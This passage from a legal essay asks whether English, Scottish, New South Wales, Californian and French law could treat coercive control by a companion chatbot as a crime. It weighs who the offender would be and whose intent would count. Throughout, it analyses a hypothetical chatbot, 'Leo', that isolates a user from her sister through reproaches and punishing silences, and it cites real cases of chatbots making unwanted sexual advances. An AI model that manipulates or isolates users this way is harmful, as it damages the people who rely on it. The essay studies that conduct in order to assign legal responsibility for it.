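The reply is that this conduct harms people because they depend on whoever is doing it, whether or not the relationship is romantic. If Leo had been Maya's flatmate or spiritual adviser, she would have lost her sister in the same way. Section 76 also covers relatives, so romance cannot be its underlying principle. The New South Wales definition of a domestic relationship goes further and includes people who depend on another person's ongoing care, paid or unpaid.

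Evidence to the Victorian inquiry supports this reply. Former group members described isolation, surveillance and a dependence that leaders had deliberately created. Of the 317 people who answered the committee's questionnaire, 94.9 per cent reported psychological harm. This shows that people can be badly harmed by this kind of control outside a couple or family, but not how common such harm is among members generally, because the respondents chose to take part in an inquiry about cults.

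Dependence alone is too broad to replace the relationship requirement. Patients depend on doctors, tenants on landlords and beginners on driving instructors, usually without abuse. A law without a relationship requirement would need some other limit, such as a stricter test of how far the offender controlled the victim.

The dilution objection also does not rule out a separate offence. It concerns the meaning of "domestic abuse" and the resources for dealing with it, and a new offence with its own name need not affect either. The Victorian committee reached this conclusion about cults.

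### Three laws without the relationship requirement

The table compares two existing laws with the offence that the Victorian committee recommended.

| | Protection from Harassment Act 1997, England and Wales | Psychological subjection, France | Group-based coercion, Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | None | None | Involvement in a group |
| Conduct | Harassment on at least two occasions, including by speech | Serious or repeated pressure, or techniques likely to impair judgement | A sustained pattern, which may be entirely non-physical |
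| Effect | Harassment includes causing alarm or distress | Subjection that seriously damages health or leads to a seriously harmful act or omission | Loss of the capacity to live, think or act independently of the group |
| Mental element | Knew or ought to have known that it was harassment | Intent | Intended, knew or ought to have known that it would coerce or control |
| Status | In force | In force since May 2024 | A recommendation |

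#### Harassment

The 1997 Act would fit a case in which a chatbot kept doing something its user had told it to stop. McGlynn and colleagues quote a Replika user who said it "continued to make sexual advances" after repeated refusals. If a person had sent those messages, the user could have a good case without having to show that the two were partners or that the messages had harmed the user's daily life.

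The Act would be less useful against gradual isolation. Courts expect harassment to be oppressive and unacceptable, not merely annoying or unreasonable. A user who welcomed the chatbot's attention would have nothing to complain about. If a user was distressed but kept opening the app, a court might be as reluctant to apply the Act as the court was in *Widdows*, because it could see a mostly affectionate exchange that both sides had continued.

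Victims can also sue under the Act and may recover damages for anxiety. In the closest precedent, a former customer sued British Gas over threatening letters that its computer system had apparently sent in error. The Court of Appeal allowed her claim to proceed, rejecting the argument that automated letters were too impersonal to count as harassment. But she had not asked for any of the letters, whereas most of a chatbot's messages are replies. The letters are more like a chatbot's unprompted notifications, such as those asking a woman where she was while she visited her boyfriend.

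McGlynn and colleagues also point to the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits harassment by service providers. Harassment includes unwanted sexual conduct that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating a hostile environment for them. Again, this describes persistent sexual advances much better than a chatbot coming between a user and her sister.

#### France's offence of subjection

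A 2001 French law punished people who exploited someone already in a state of subjection. A law of 10 May 2024 against cult-like abuses made it a crime to put or keep a person in that state, under Article 223-15-3 of the Penal Code. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. It rises to five years and €750,000 if the victim is a child or particularly vulnerable, or if the offender acts through an online service or digital medium.

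Although cults prompted the law, the article does not require a group, a leader or a belief system. The conduct it describes is closer to a chatbot's than the conduct described in any of the other laws. Leo's reproaches and silences could count as repeated pressure, and a prosecutor might describe constant flattery as a technique likely to impair judgement.

The required result is much harder to prove. Maya lost touch with her sister and was late for work, which a court might not consider seriously harmful. The case would be stronger if she had become severely depressed, or had given up medical treatment because Leo told her to. The prosecution would also have to show that she was in a state of subjection, which means more than relying on someone for company or advice.

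This article does not require distress, so a contented user could still be a victim. For example, someone who happily stopped taking essential medicine at a chatbot's urging would have suffered serious harm. But French law generally requires intent for an offence this serious, so the article probably would not cover a harmful pattern that nobody intended.

#### The proposals on cults

The Victorian committee recommended that the state's law reform commission design the new offence by July 2028 and that the government introduce legislation by February 2029. The committee said the offence should apply only where control is "sufficiently total or pervasive" to suppress a person's capacity to live, think or act independently of the group. Apparent consent would not be a defence if it resulted from coercion.

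That rule on consent would help in cases where the victim seemed happy, which is where section 76 is weakest. The committee also wanted the law to concentrate on people who create, maintain and benefit from systems of control, a description that fits a provider better than "intimate partner" does.

A single companion chatbot is not a group, though, and few users would be under the total or pervasive control that the test requires. The committee recognises a safe group by whether people join with a proper understanding of it, can express doubts without punishment, and can leave without losing their family, money or safety. Most chatbot users can leave without those losses. The exceptions would be people who had already lost everyone else, and a court would then have to decide whether the chatbot had caused that loss.

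The proposal's future is uncertain. According to the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults and organised fringe groups* (2026), the committee presented its report on 29 July 2026 and the government had six months to respond. An election in November then brought the Liberals to power. In a note to cult survivors, *What Happens to the Cult Inquiry Now?*, McIvor (2026) expects the new government to concentrate on economic cuts but thinks the proposal could still go ahead. The Australian Christian Lobby opposes it, arguing that existing criminal law is enough (The Daily Aus, *Victorian inquiry report leaks details of cult survivors*).

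The UK MP Sam Carling called for new legislation in *Change the law to protect against abuse by cults and religious groups* (2026), ten months after the Home Office said that section 76 was meant for people who are personally connected. If Parliament followed the Victorian model, the law would still exclude most companion chatbots because it would require a group. The French model would not require one, but a prosecutor would have to identify an offender who intended to put the user in a state of subjection.

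## Who would the offender be?

France's offence of subjection does not require a relationship, but a prosecutor using it would still have to name a defendant. The chatbot, its provider, the provider's senior managers, the developer of the underlying model and the author of the persona all contribute to what the chatbot writes. Sometimes a human partner uses the chatbot against the victim, and only that partner clearly fits section 76.

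### The chatbot

Humans and companies have legal personality, meaning they can hold rights and owe duties, but software does not. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published a statement on civil liability for harm from AI. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the statement's premise is that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable.

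A criminal charge against a chatbot would fail for the same reason. Section 76 applies to "a person", and a chatbot is not one. It also could not pay a fine or serve a prison sentence.

Air Canada once tried to rely on the idea that a chatbot is separate from its owner. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused because its policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel.

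In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He said the argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, when it was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

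The decision is a weak precedent for an English criminal case. It comes from a Canadian small-claims tribunal, Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada explained neither its argument nor how the chatbot worked. Hedley (2024), in a message to other academic lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Still, Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the UK taskforce similarly found that, in English civil law, businesses cannot escape responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information.

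*Moffatt* therefore supports treating a chatbot's messages as the provider's own. It does not help establish the mental element, because negligent misrepresentation requires only carelessness.

### The provider

In English criminal statutes, "a person" normally includes a company, and section 76 does not exclude companies. A company cannot be imprisoned, but that would not prevent a charge, because the court can impose a fine for this offence.

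The wording of section 76 still makes a company an unlikely defendant. McGlynn and colleagues cite it as an offence whose language implicitly exempts companies, since it refers to spouses, relatives and intimate partners. New South Wales law excludes companies more plainly by requiring the offender to be an adult individual.

Some providers try to place responsibility on their users. McGlynn and colleagues report that xAI's terms assign users liability for what its chatbot Grok writes, and that Character.AI takes a similar approach. Such terms may matter in a dispute about money, but a company cannot use a contract to decide who has committed a crime.

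A company acts and thinks only through people, so a prosecutor also needs rules of attribution, which treat a person's act or state of mind as the company's. English law has three that might apply: the directing-mind rule, vicarious liability and section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

### The directing-mind rule

For over a century, a company could be guilty of an offence with a mental element only if its "directing mind and will" had committed it. Simons Muirhead Burton's *Taxi for "directing mind and will"! A suitable vehicle has arrived* (2026) traces this rule to a 1915 case, which the House of Lords affirmed in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972). In practice, the directing mind was usually a board member.

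Even a company's most senior executives did not always count as its directing mind. When prosecutors charged Barclays over the way it had raised capital, the High Court held in 2018 that the chief executive and chief financial officer did not have that status for the transaction, because authority over it lay with committees of the board.

The rule favoured large companies. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) explains that a small firm often has one or two directors who oversee everything, whereas a large one spreads responsibility so widely that prosecutors struggled to find anyone who met the test. A company whose two founders wrote their companion app's instructions themselves would have been easier to prosecute than one with separate teams for training, product design and safety.

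McGlynn and colleagues described the law as of 9 March 2026, when the directing-mind rule still applied to offences such as section 76. They argued that harm from chatbots may result from culpable design choices, but that the rule did not make a company liable for a bad culture or policy. The chatbot, which produced the abuse, was not the company's directing mind.

### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability makes one person legally responsible for another person's wrongdoing. It is rare in criminal law, and the most common example is a shop owner who is liable for an employee's acts.

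McGlynn and colleagues consider two forms of vicarious liability and reject both. The first applies when someone delegates a legal duty to another person, and a chatbot is not a person. The second attributes one person's act to another, but the chatbot would have to have committed the crime, including the mental element. They also think the wording of offences such as the one in section 76 shows that Parliament intended liability to be personal.

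A prosecutor could try to avoid part of this objection by following *Moffatt* and treating the messages as the provider's own acts. The prosecutor would then not need to show that the chatbot had committed a crime, but would still have to show that the company or someone in it had the required mental element and relationship with the victim.

Civil courts use vicarious liability more freely. In *Majrowski* (2006), the House of Lords held that employers could be liable for harassment by their employees (Keen, *Crossing the Line*, 2009). The UK taskforce does not think this extends to AI. It reasons that a company can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is also liable (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026). A company could therefore be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses a chatbot, but not for the chatbot itself.

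The law makes a partial exception for duties that no one can hand over to others, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If a hospital gave patients a support chatbot that harmed them, the hospital would probably be liable even if it had not been careless in letting them use it. This liability would help a patient claim damages, but it would not make the hospital guilty of a crime.

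### Senior managers and section 250

Under section 250, which came into force on 29 June 2026, a company also commits any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Parliament introduced this test in 2023 for economic crimes such as fraud, and section 250 extends it to all offences. Wallace's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that these include offences under Scottish law, so the test covers the Scottish domestic abuse offence as well as the section 76 offence.

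According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), a senior manager is someone with a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to manage them, whatever their job title. The firm says the prosecution must prove the underlying offence against that manager, including any mental element. The manager's act must also be of a type that they had authority to do, or that someone in their position would ordinarily do. The company need not have authorised the crime.

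Suppose Leo, from the earlier log, is a companion chatbot, and Dana is head of product at the company that runs it. Dana approves a feature that makes companions go silent when users miss a check-in. Tests show that it distresses many users, but she keeps it because they come back more often. Maya is one of those users.

Dana is probably a senior manager, and approving features is part of her job. Under the directing-mind rule, the company could have argued that she was not senior enough for her conduct to count as its own, but section 250 largely removes that argument.

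But Dana has never met Maya and has no personal connection with her, so she has not committed the section 76 offence, and there is no offence to attribute to the company. If Dana were Maya's sister or girlfriend, she might have committed it, but the company would then argue that controlling a relative or partner was not part of her job.

Despite its breadth, section 250 thus changes only part of McGlynn and colleagues' analysis. It resolves their objection that the guilty individual must be the company's directing mind. It does not resolve their doubts about the personal connection, or their complaint that a company escapes liability when its culture or policies cause the harm and no individual has committed a crime.

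It matters more for harassment, which does not require a relationship. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists harassment among the offences for which companies could now, in principle, face liability. If Dana knew that companions kept making sexual advances to users who had told them to stop, and left the feature running, the main difficulty for the prosecution would shift from her seniority to proving that the messages were her course of conduct, although she wrote none of them, and that she had the necessary knowledge.

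Many providers are foreign, but section 250 applies to companies wherever they are incorporated. Reed Smith describes a narrow exception for cases where all the conduct takes place outside the UK and the company would not have committed the offence if it had acted directly. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) warns that companies can be liable for some conduct that occurs entirely abroad. If Dana worked in California and Maya read the messages in Leeds, the parties could dispute where the conduct took place.

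Prosecutors may use the new power cautiously. By May 2026 they had brought no cases under the 2023 version, according to Slaughter and May. They must consider whether a prosecution is in the public interest. A company cannot rely on its compliance procedures as a defence, but good procedures would count against prosecuting it. Prosecution would be more likely if the company had ignored warnings. Internal test results like Dana's could therefore affect the decision to charge, as well as being used as evidence at trial.

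### One person must satisfy every element

Section 250 does not remove the main obstacle, which is that the same person must engage in the behaviour, be personally connected to the victim, and know or be in a position to know the effect. With a companion chatbot, different parties meet these requirements.

| Candidate | Part in the messages | Relationship with the user | What they may know about the user |
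|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Generates them | Appears to be the partner | Stored text, but no knowledge that the law recognises |
| Provider | Runs the service and sets its instructions | Supplier and customer | Whatever is in its records |
| Senior manager | May approve the design | Usually none | Complaints and test results, rarely about one user |
| Developer of the underlying model | Trains the model | Usually none | General risks |
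| Persona author | Writes the character | None, unless they know the user | Usually nothing |
| Human partner | Chooses the chatbot and instructs it | Intimate partner | The victim's life, and often the effect |

The problem can also arise without AI. Suppose six workers in a fraud operation take turns writing to a woman as "Daniel", whom she believes to be her boyfriend. She may feel close to Daniel, but it is hard to say which of the six is in an intimate relationship with her. A worker who sent a few messages on one night may know nothing of the rest. Prosecutors would probably charge the group with fraud rather than under section 76. The case still differs from a chatbot's, because the six workers are people who agreed on a plan, which a model and a persona cannot do.

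Under English law, someone who knowingly assists or encourages a crime can be guilty as an accessory. If a man controls his wife and a friend reads her messages for him, the friend can be guilty even without a personal connection to the wife, because the husband has one. But the husband must commit the offence. When a chatbot drives the abuse, no user commits an offence, so McGlynn and colleagues conclude that the provider cannot be an accessory.

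Parliament has also created offences that avoid the problem of attribution. A company can be guilty of failing to prevent bribery, fraud or the facilitation of tax evasion by its employees or others acting for it, unless it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent the crime. No such offence exists for coercive control, and one that followed the same model would still require a human being to commit the abuse.

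The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which applies only when someone has died, comes closest to combining the failings of several people. A jury can consider how a company's senior management as a whole organised its activities, without finding any one manager guilty. Section 250 uses that Act's definition of a senior manager but still requires one manager to have committed the whole offence.

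### The British Gas letters

The best authority for combining what different employees know is *Ferguson v British Gas*, the civil harassment claim over automated letters. British Gas threatened to cut off Ms Ferguson's gas, take her to court and report her to credit rating agencies. She contacted the company several times without success.

British Gas asked the courts to dismiss the claim before trial. Nearly Legal's *The gas man cometh* (2009) sets out the company's arguments. British Gas said that its conduct was not serious enough, and that the claimant could not have felt harassed because she knew the threats were unjustified. It also argued that letters sent automatically by a computer could not be harassment, and that she had to identify a particular human being with the necessary knowledge.

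The Court of Appeal refused to dismiss the claim. In *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd*, Lord Justice Jacob summed up the company's position as that such letters were acceptable if they were "all just done by computer". According to a case summary by 5RB, a barristers' chambers, the court could not see why a large company should escape liability for conduct that would be harassment if an individual did it. The court also pointed out that the 1997 Act has no defence for accidental harassment.

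The court also said Ms Ferguson did not have to name a directing mind. Its provisional view was that employees' knowledge counts as their company's, even if top management has never heard of the case. Ms Ferguson did not have to prove actual knowledge anyway, because it was enough that the company ought to have known.

This reasoning would help a chatbot's user. Suppose one employee of a companion app reads complaints about sexual advances, another sees that the messages continue after users object, and a third controls the chatbot's instructions. On the *Ferguson* view, the company might know all of this even if no single employee did.

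But the court decided only that Ms Ferguson had an arguable case against British Gas, and its remarks about employees' knowledge were provisional. Civil and criminal harassment cases require equally serious conduct, but their rules of attribution differ. A prosecutor could not use *Ferguson* to avoid proving the offence against a senior manager under section 250.

Even if a criminal court followed both *Ferguson* and *Moffatt* and treated the messages, and perhaps the knowledge, as the provider's, the provider would not be in an intimate relationship with the user. The two cases therefore support a civil claim for harassment much better than a charge under section 76. McGlynn and colleagues see *Ferguson* as a possible analogy for a company's automated outputs, but add that the courts would still have to establish that it applies.

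### The developer of the underlying model

The provider of a companion app may use a model that another company developed. That developer has usually had no dealings with the app's users. The developer may have made the model too agreeable, but the provider could have added the instructions that made the companion act possessively. When one company fills both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the distinction between them does not help its defence.

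Legal IT Insider reports that, under the UK taskforce's statement, developers of general-purpose models will not usually face civil liability for unforeseeable downstream harms. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that, under the same statement, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when acting autonomously. As evidence about manipulative companions accumulates, developers will find it harder to call the harm unforeseeable.

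Civil law can sometimes hold several contributors responsible for one injury. If each breached a duty of care, a victim may have to show only that a breach "materially contributed" to the harm, even if no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why this rule could not apply to AI. It might help a user harmed by the combination of a sycophantic model and a possessive persona. But the rule deals with causation, and each defendant must still have breached their own duty. A prosecutor could not use it to combine a developer's conduct with a provider's knowledge.

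*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, concerns harm that nobody caused deliberately. The paper is not binding, and criminal liability for a developer would be harder to establish than civil liability.

### The author of a persona

Persona authors can more directly influence what a user reads. McGlynn and colleagues point out that some platforms let persona authors build an entire scenario around an abuser and a victim. The model then acts abusively because the author defined the character that way.

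Responsibility depends on who wrote Leo's persona. If Maya wrote it herself, she cannot be guilty of controlling herself. If a stranger wrote it and published it for anyone to use, the stranger had some influence on the messages but has no relationship with Maya and probably does not know she exists. The author of the Character.AI persona that threatened suicide had based it on a character in a book, which is very different from setting out to frighten a particular woman.

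The chatbot cannot commit an offence, so the stranger could not be its accessory. Writing an abusive character also does not show that the author wanted anyone to suffer real abuse, since novelists write such characters too. The author's legal position changes if the persona is written for a particular victim. If Maya's former boyfriend created Leo, gave it details of her life and persuaded her to use it, he could be personally connected to her and responsible for the messages he had set it up to send.

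### A human who uses the chatbot against the victim

Attribution is much simpler when a human directs the abuse, as a recent American case shows. James Florence Jr. spent 16 years harassing women he knew. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), he programmed at least three chatbots with one victim's name, image and personal details. The chatbots held sexually explicit conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her.

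McGlynn and colleagues add that Florence used the platforms CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI. He set one chatbot to suggest "Why don't you come over?", and strangers pulled into the woman's driveway. He had also given a chatbot her employment history, her husband's name and workplace, and the date of her mother's death.

Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. In July 2025 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. His guilt did not depend on whether the chatbots knew what they were doing, because he chose the victim, supplied her details and used the chatbots as tools.

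The case is not a precedent for chatbot-driven abuse. The chatbots talked to strangers, not the victim, and were a small part of a campaign that also involved hacking, fake accounts and doctored images. Because Florence pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how far he was responsible for what the chatbots wrote. In England, his friendship with the victim would not have counted as a personal connection under section 76, though prosecutors could have considered stalking or harassment charges.

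If a husband used chatbots in the same way to isolate or frighten his wife, section 76 could apply to him. He would have the required relationship with her, and the court could treat the chatbots' messages as part of his own behaviour even though he had written only the instructions, just as it could if he had set his phone to send her a threat every morning.

The provider could then be an accessory, because there would be a human offender to assist. McGlynn and colleagues give the example of a provider that learns its chatbot is widely giving people personalised advice on stalking and does nothing. They think a court could plausibly treat this inaction as assistance. In March 2026, the prosecution would also have had to identify a directing mind who met every requirement, but under section 250 a senior manager is enough. The manager would need no personal connection with the victim, since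 the abusive partner already has one, but would still need the intention and knowledge required of an accessory.

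## Whose intent or knowledge would count?

The three criminal offences all require a particular state of mind, but a chatbot could come to control a user without anyone at the company planning it. New South Wales requires intent to coerce or control. Recklessness is enough in Scotland, "ought to know" is enough under section 76, and California's civil rule requires no intent. If a chatbot became controlling by accident, its provider would probably fall only within the Californian rule. If the provider learned of the harm and carried on, it could also fall within the Scottish offence and section 76.

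To test this on the 90-day log, suppose again that Leo is a companion chatbot and Maya is a user. Suppose also that a court accepts their relationship as intimate and attributes Leo's messages and the senior managers' states of mind to the provider. A court is unlikely to go that far, but assuming it does leaves the mental element as the only issue.

### One log and four companies

The log records what Leo wrote, but not what the company knew. In the table, Leo's messages and Maya's misery stay the same, and only the company's knowledge changes.

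| The company | New South Wales: intent to coerce or control | Scotland: intent or recklessness as to harm | Section 76: knew or ought to know | California: purpose or effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Leo on users' ratings and saw no sign of harm | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Knew from tests that Leo's silences distressed many users | Probably not | Probably | Uncertain | Probably |
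| Also read a complaint from Maya and changed nothing | Uncertain | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Designed the silences to make users obey, but expected them to be happy | Probably | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |

A New South Wales jury can infer intent from conduct. The Judicial Commission of NSW suggests telling jurors, where appropriate, that they may readily find intent if a result was the "obvious and inevitable consequence" of what the accused did. The prosecution must prove intent for the course of conduct as a whole, not for each act, so Leo's many affectionate messages would not defeat the charge. But control is not an inevitable result of training a chatbot on ratings, or even of the silences, since many users would close the app.

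Scottish law is easier to apply to the company that ran the tests. Recklessness generally means unreasonably going ahead despite a known risk, although definitions vary. The company knew that users found the silences distressing and kept them because users came back more often.

The last company shows that the tests differ in what they require, not only in how strict they are. It wanted obedience, which is the focus of the New South Wales offence. But if it honestly and reasonably expected users to enjoy being told what to do, it had no reason to foresee psychological harm or serious distress.

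### Harm to some users and harm to Maya

Under the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, the offender must know, or be in a position to know, that the behaviour "will have a serious effect on B", the victim. This is difficult for a prosecutor to prove with evidence about users in general, because "will" means more than "might" and "B" is a specific person.

Suppose the company's tests find that Leo's silences seriously distress one user in ten. If 100,000 people use the feature, the company can be almost certain that about 10,000 of them will be seriously distressed. But it knows only that Maya has a one-in-ten chance of being among them. A court might call the company reckless towards her, but it is hard to say the company knows that the silences will seriously affect her.

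Intent is different, because a person can intend to harm people he has never heard of. A man who poisons a well intends to harm whoever drinks from it. Similarly, a company that set out to control all its users could intend to control Maya without knowing her name.

A complaint would change the answer under section 76. Suppose Maya writes to customer support on 5 May, the day after Leo stopped speaking to her, and says she cannot concentrate at work for fear of missing another check-in. An employee reads the message and sends a standard reply. Leo then sends her messages on 13, 22 and 29 May. The company has had information about this victim since 5 May, and those three messages could be enough for repeated behaviour.

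Without a complaint, the prosecution could rely on the data on the company's own servers, which includes all eleven apologies Maya made to Leo on 4 May. The test in section 76 is what a reasonable person "in possession of the same information" would know, and anyone who read those apologies would see that something was wrong.

It is unclear whether a company possesses information in this sense if no employee has looked at it. A prosecutor could argue that the company's software used the stored messages to write Leo's replies, so the company cannot treat them as unread. The company could answer that, by this reasoning, it would know everything its users had ever typed and would have to monitor private conversations. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations shows that AI models can look for harmful patterns without people reading the text. This weakens the privacy objection, but it does not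 show that section 76 requires a company to look.

Under this test, a company could therefore benefit from collecting less information. McGlynn and colleagues propose a dangerous deployment offence that would largely avoid this problem, because a company would be guilty if it failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent harms, such as content that risks serious psychological harm to users. They compare this with dangerous driving, where a driver can be guilty without knowing who might be hurt.

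### What Leo's messages show about Leo

The log proves little about whether Leo intended to isolate Maya, although a reader might see a motive in "Your sister wants to come between us." A language model can write like a jealous boyfriend because its training text contained many of them, and with a different persona the same model might urge Maya to ring her sister. If Maya asked Leo whether he was trying to isolate her, a denial would prove just as little, because it would also be text that the model had produced to suit the conversation.

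Behaviour over time is better evidence of a goal. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) asked an AI agent to build a working web server with a login system, then sabotaged the attempt by removing files, revoking permissions and corrupting settings. In fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. When a command failed, it usually tried another method and hardly ever just repeated the command. Courts treat this kind of persistence as evidence of purpose in people, and Gervais and Nay argue that it can be legally relevant in AI too. They accept that it does not show the agent "desired" anything.

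Leo's messages about Maya's sister could look similarly persistent, because they grew more insistent after the first one failed to stop Maya from ringing her. But a simpler explanation is that a model writes each reply to fit the conversation so far, so its replies as a jealous boyfriend can become more jealous as the conversation goes on. Researchers could rerun the conversation with a Maya who stopped seeing her sister in March, and check whether the pressure stopped. They would learn how Leo's behaviour was organised, but not whether he wanted anything. Moreover, the researchers in the server experiment had set the goal themselves.

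Gervais and Nay think the law doesn't need an answer, because it uses intent to allocate responsibility and doesn't have to establish what anyone was actually thinking. They cite *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which an American court held a man to a written agreement to sell his farm, although he said he had been joking. The court relied on the impression his words and conduct reasonably gave. Courts also convict companies of crimes, although companies have no minds. Gervais and Nay would treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, and attribute it to the people or companies responsible for the system.

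Contract law protects people who rely on appearances. Maya may reasonably have believed that Leo meant what he wrote, and that might justify compensating her. But criminal law punishes people who deserve blame, and her belief is a poor reason to convict someone who never saw the messages.

### Judging AI by an objective standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the view that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depended on the program's intention, a company could escape it by replacing an employee with software. Where the law requires an intention, they suggest presuming that AI programs "intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions". Where the law would require purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they suggest testing instead whether the people who designed,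 maintained and deployed the program behaved reasonably.

Their reason is that tests of a person's actual state of mind exist mainly to protect human freedom. American law, for example, makes it hard for public figures to sue for defamation because people who feared being sued over an honest mistake would say less. A chatbot has no political liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit does not discourage it from speaking.

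On the facts in the log, this proposal would make the greatest difference in New South Wales. The company that trained Leo on ratings did not intend Leo to isolate people, but under the proposal a court could ask whether the company should have foreseen that Leo would do so, and whether it took reasonable care to prevent this. The proposal would change less under section 76, which already has an objective test.

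Ayres and Balkin's argument about freedom is much weaker when a human being is on trial. They say themselves that humans are always "the real parties in interest" in the use of technology. If prosecutors charged Dana, the head of product who approved the silences, she could go to prison, and she has the interests that tests of intent protect. Replacing intent with reasonableness would turn a serious criminal offence into one of carelessness, and only a legislature could properly make that change. The argument is more persuasive for Ayres and Balkin's two worked examples, defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money.

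Gervais and Nay criticise Ayres and Balkin for underestimating how often the law already attributes intent without looking for a mental state. The two pairs disagree little in practice, because both would hold people and companies responsible rather than the software.

### Looking to the programmer

Courts have already had to determine the state of mind behind an automated act. In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered a series of trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2's trading program offered to sell the cryptocurrency ether at about 10 bitcoin per unit whenever the exchange had too few other offers to supply a price. In April 2017, a fault on the exchange caused such a shortage, and the exchange's software automatically bought ether for some customers at far above the market price.

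Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake, and that B2C2 knew or should have known this. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Mr Boonen. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he wrote the program to take advantage of this. He needed to foresee only the type of mistake, not the particular one. The court could also consider what he learned after writing the program and before the trades.

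The court found that Boonen had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. He knew the exchange might run out of offers, but he thought a sale at that price was unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. Quoine's argument about mistake therefore failed.

*Quoine* would fit best if a programmer had written a fixed rule that made Leo go silent after a missed check-in. A court could ask whether the programmer knew that users would obey because they feared another silence. The programmer would not need to have foreseen Maya, her sister or the events of 4 May.

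But training may have produced the silence, in which case no programmer chose it. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the programmer's knowledge mattered because such algorithms generally do only what they are programmed to do. The trial judge had expressly limited the rule to "deterministic computer programs", according to SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* Such programs always produce the same output from the same input. Engineers can make a language model deterministic too, but they still cannot find its future replies by reading its code, as Boonen could find a price by reading his.

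*Quoine* is also a civil case about contracts, and English criminal courts do not have to follow it. Its most useful idea for a chatbot case is that knowing about a type of harm can be enough. A developer could not avoid being treated as knowing by refusing to look, because the court treated wilful blindness, or shutting one's eyes to the obvious, as actual knowledge.

### Finding intent in a company's system

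Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, would look for intent in the company instead of in any individual. In *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022), she argues that companies show their intentions through the systems they adopt and operate. In her analogy, someone who follows a cake recipe means to make a cake, even if they use a programmable food processor. If the recipe always produces pancakes, and the cook keeps following it and starts selling the pancakes, the cook means to make pancakes, whatever the recipe is called.

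Bant separates three states of mind that a system can reveal:

- A company generally intends the conduct its system carries out.
- It intends a specific result if the system is suited to producing that result and always or usually does so.
- It is reckless if it unreasonably continues despite an obvious risk or repeated harm.

Bant's example of an automated system is the Australian financial group AMP, which charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice between 2015 and 2019. Software deducted the fees, and AMP had no working process for noticing that a customer had died. Since all customers die eventually, Bant argues that the unlawful charges were inevitable and that AMP must have known this. AMP kept taking the money after someone told it about the problem, and she considers the inference that it intended to do so "irresistible". This is her analysis, not a court's finding,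 and the Australian regulator dropped its criminal case.

Bant's theory can be applied to Leo even though no programmer chose the silence, because the company chose to train on ratings, release the result, measure return visits and leave the feature running. If complaints about silences accumulated and the company had no process for acting on them, that would be evidence of recklessness. A published policy against manipulation would not help the company much, because Bant gives more weight to what a company does than to what it says.

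An intent to control is harder to find because, while death is certain, Leo's silence controls only some users. If most users ignore it, control is not the system's usual result, so by Bant's definition the company did not specifically intend it. The theory therefore helps more with proving recklessness under Scottish law than with proving the intent required for the New South Wales offence.

The strongest objection to the theory is that organisations constantly produce results that nobody in them wants. A hospital's appointment system may reliably keep patients waiting for hours, but it would be odd to say the hospital intends them to wait. Bant would treat a failure to correct known harm as evidence of the company's attitude. That is reasonable when a remedy is cheap and obvious, as it was for AMP, but less so when engineers do not know how to remove a harmful behaviour without creating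 another.

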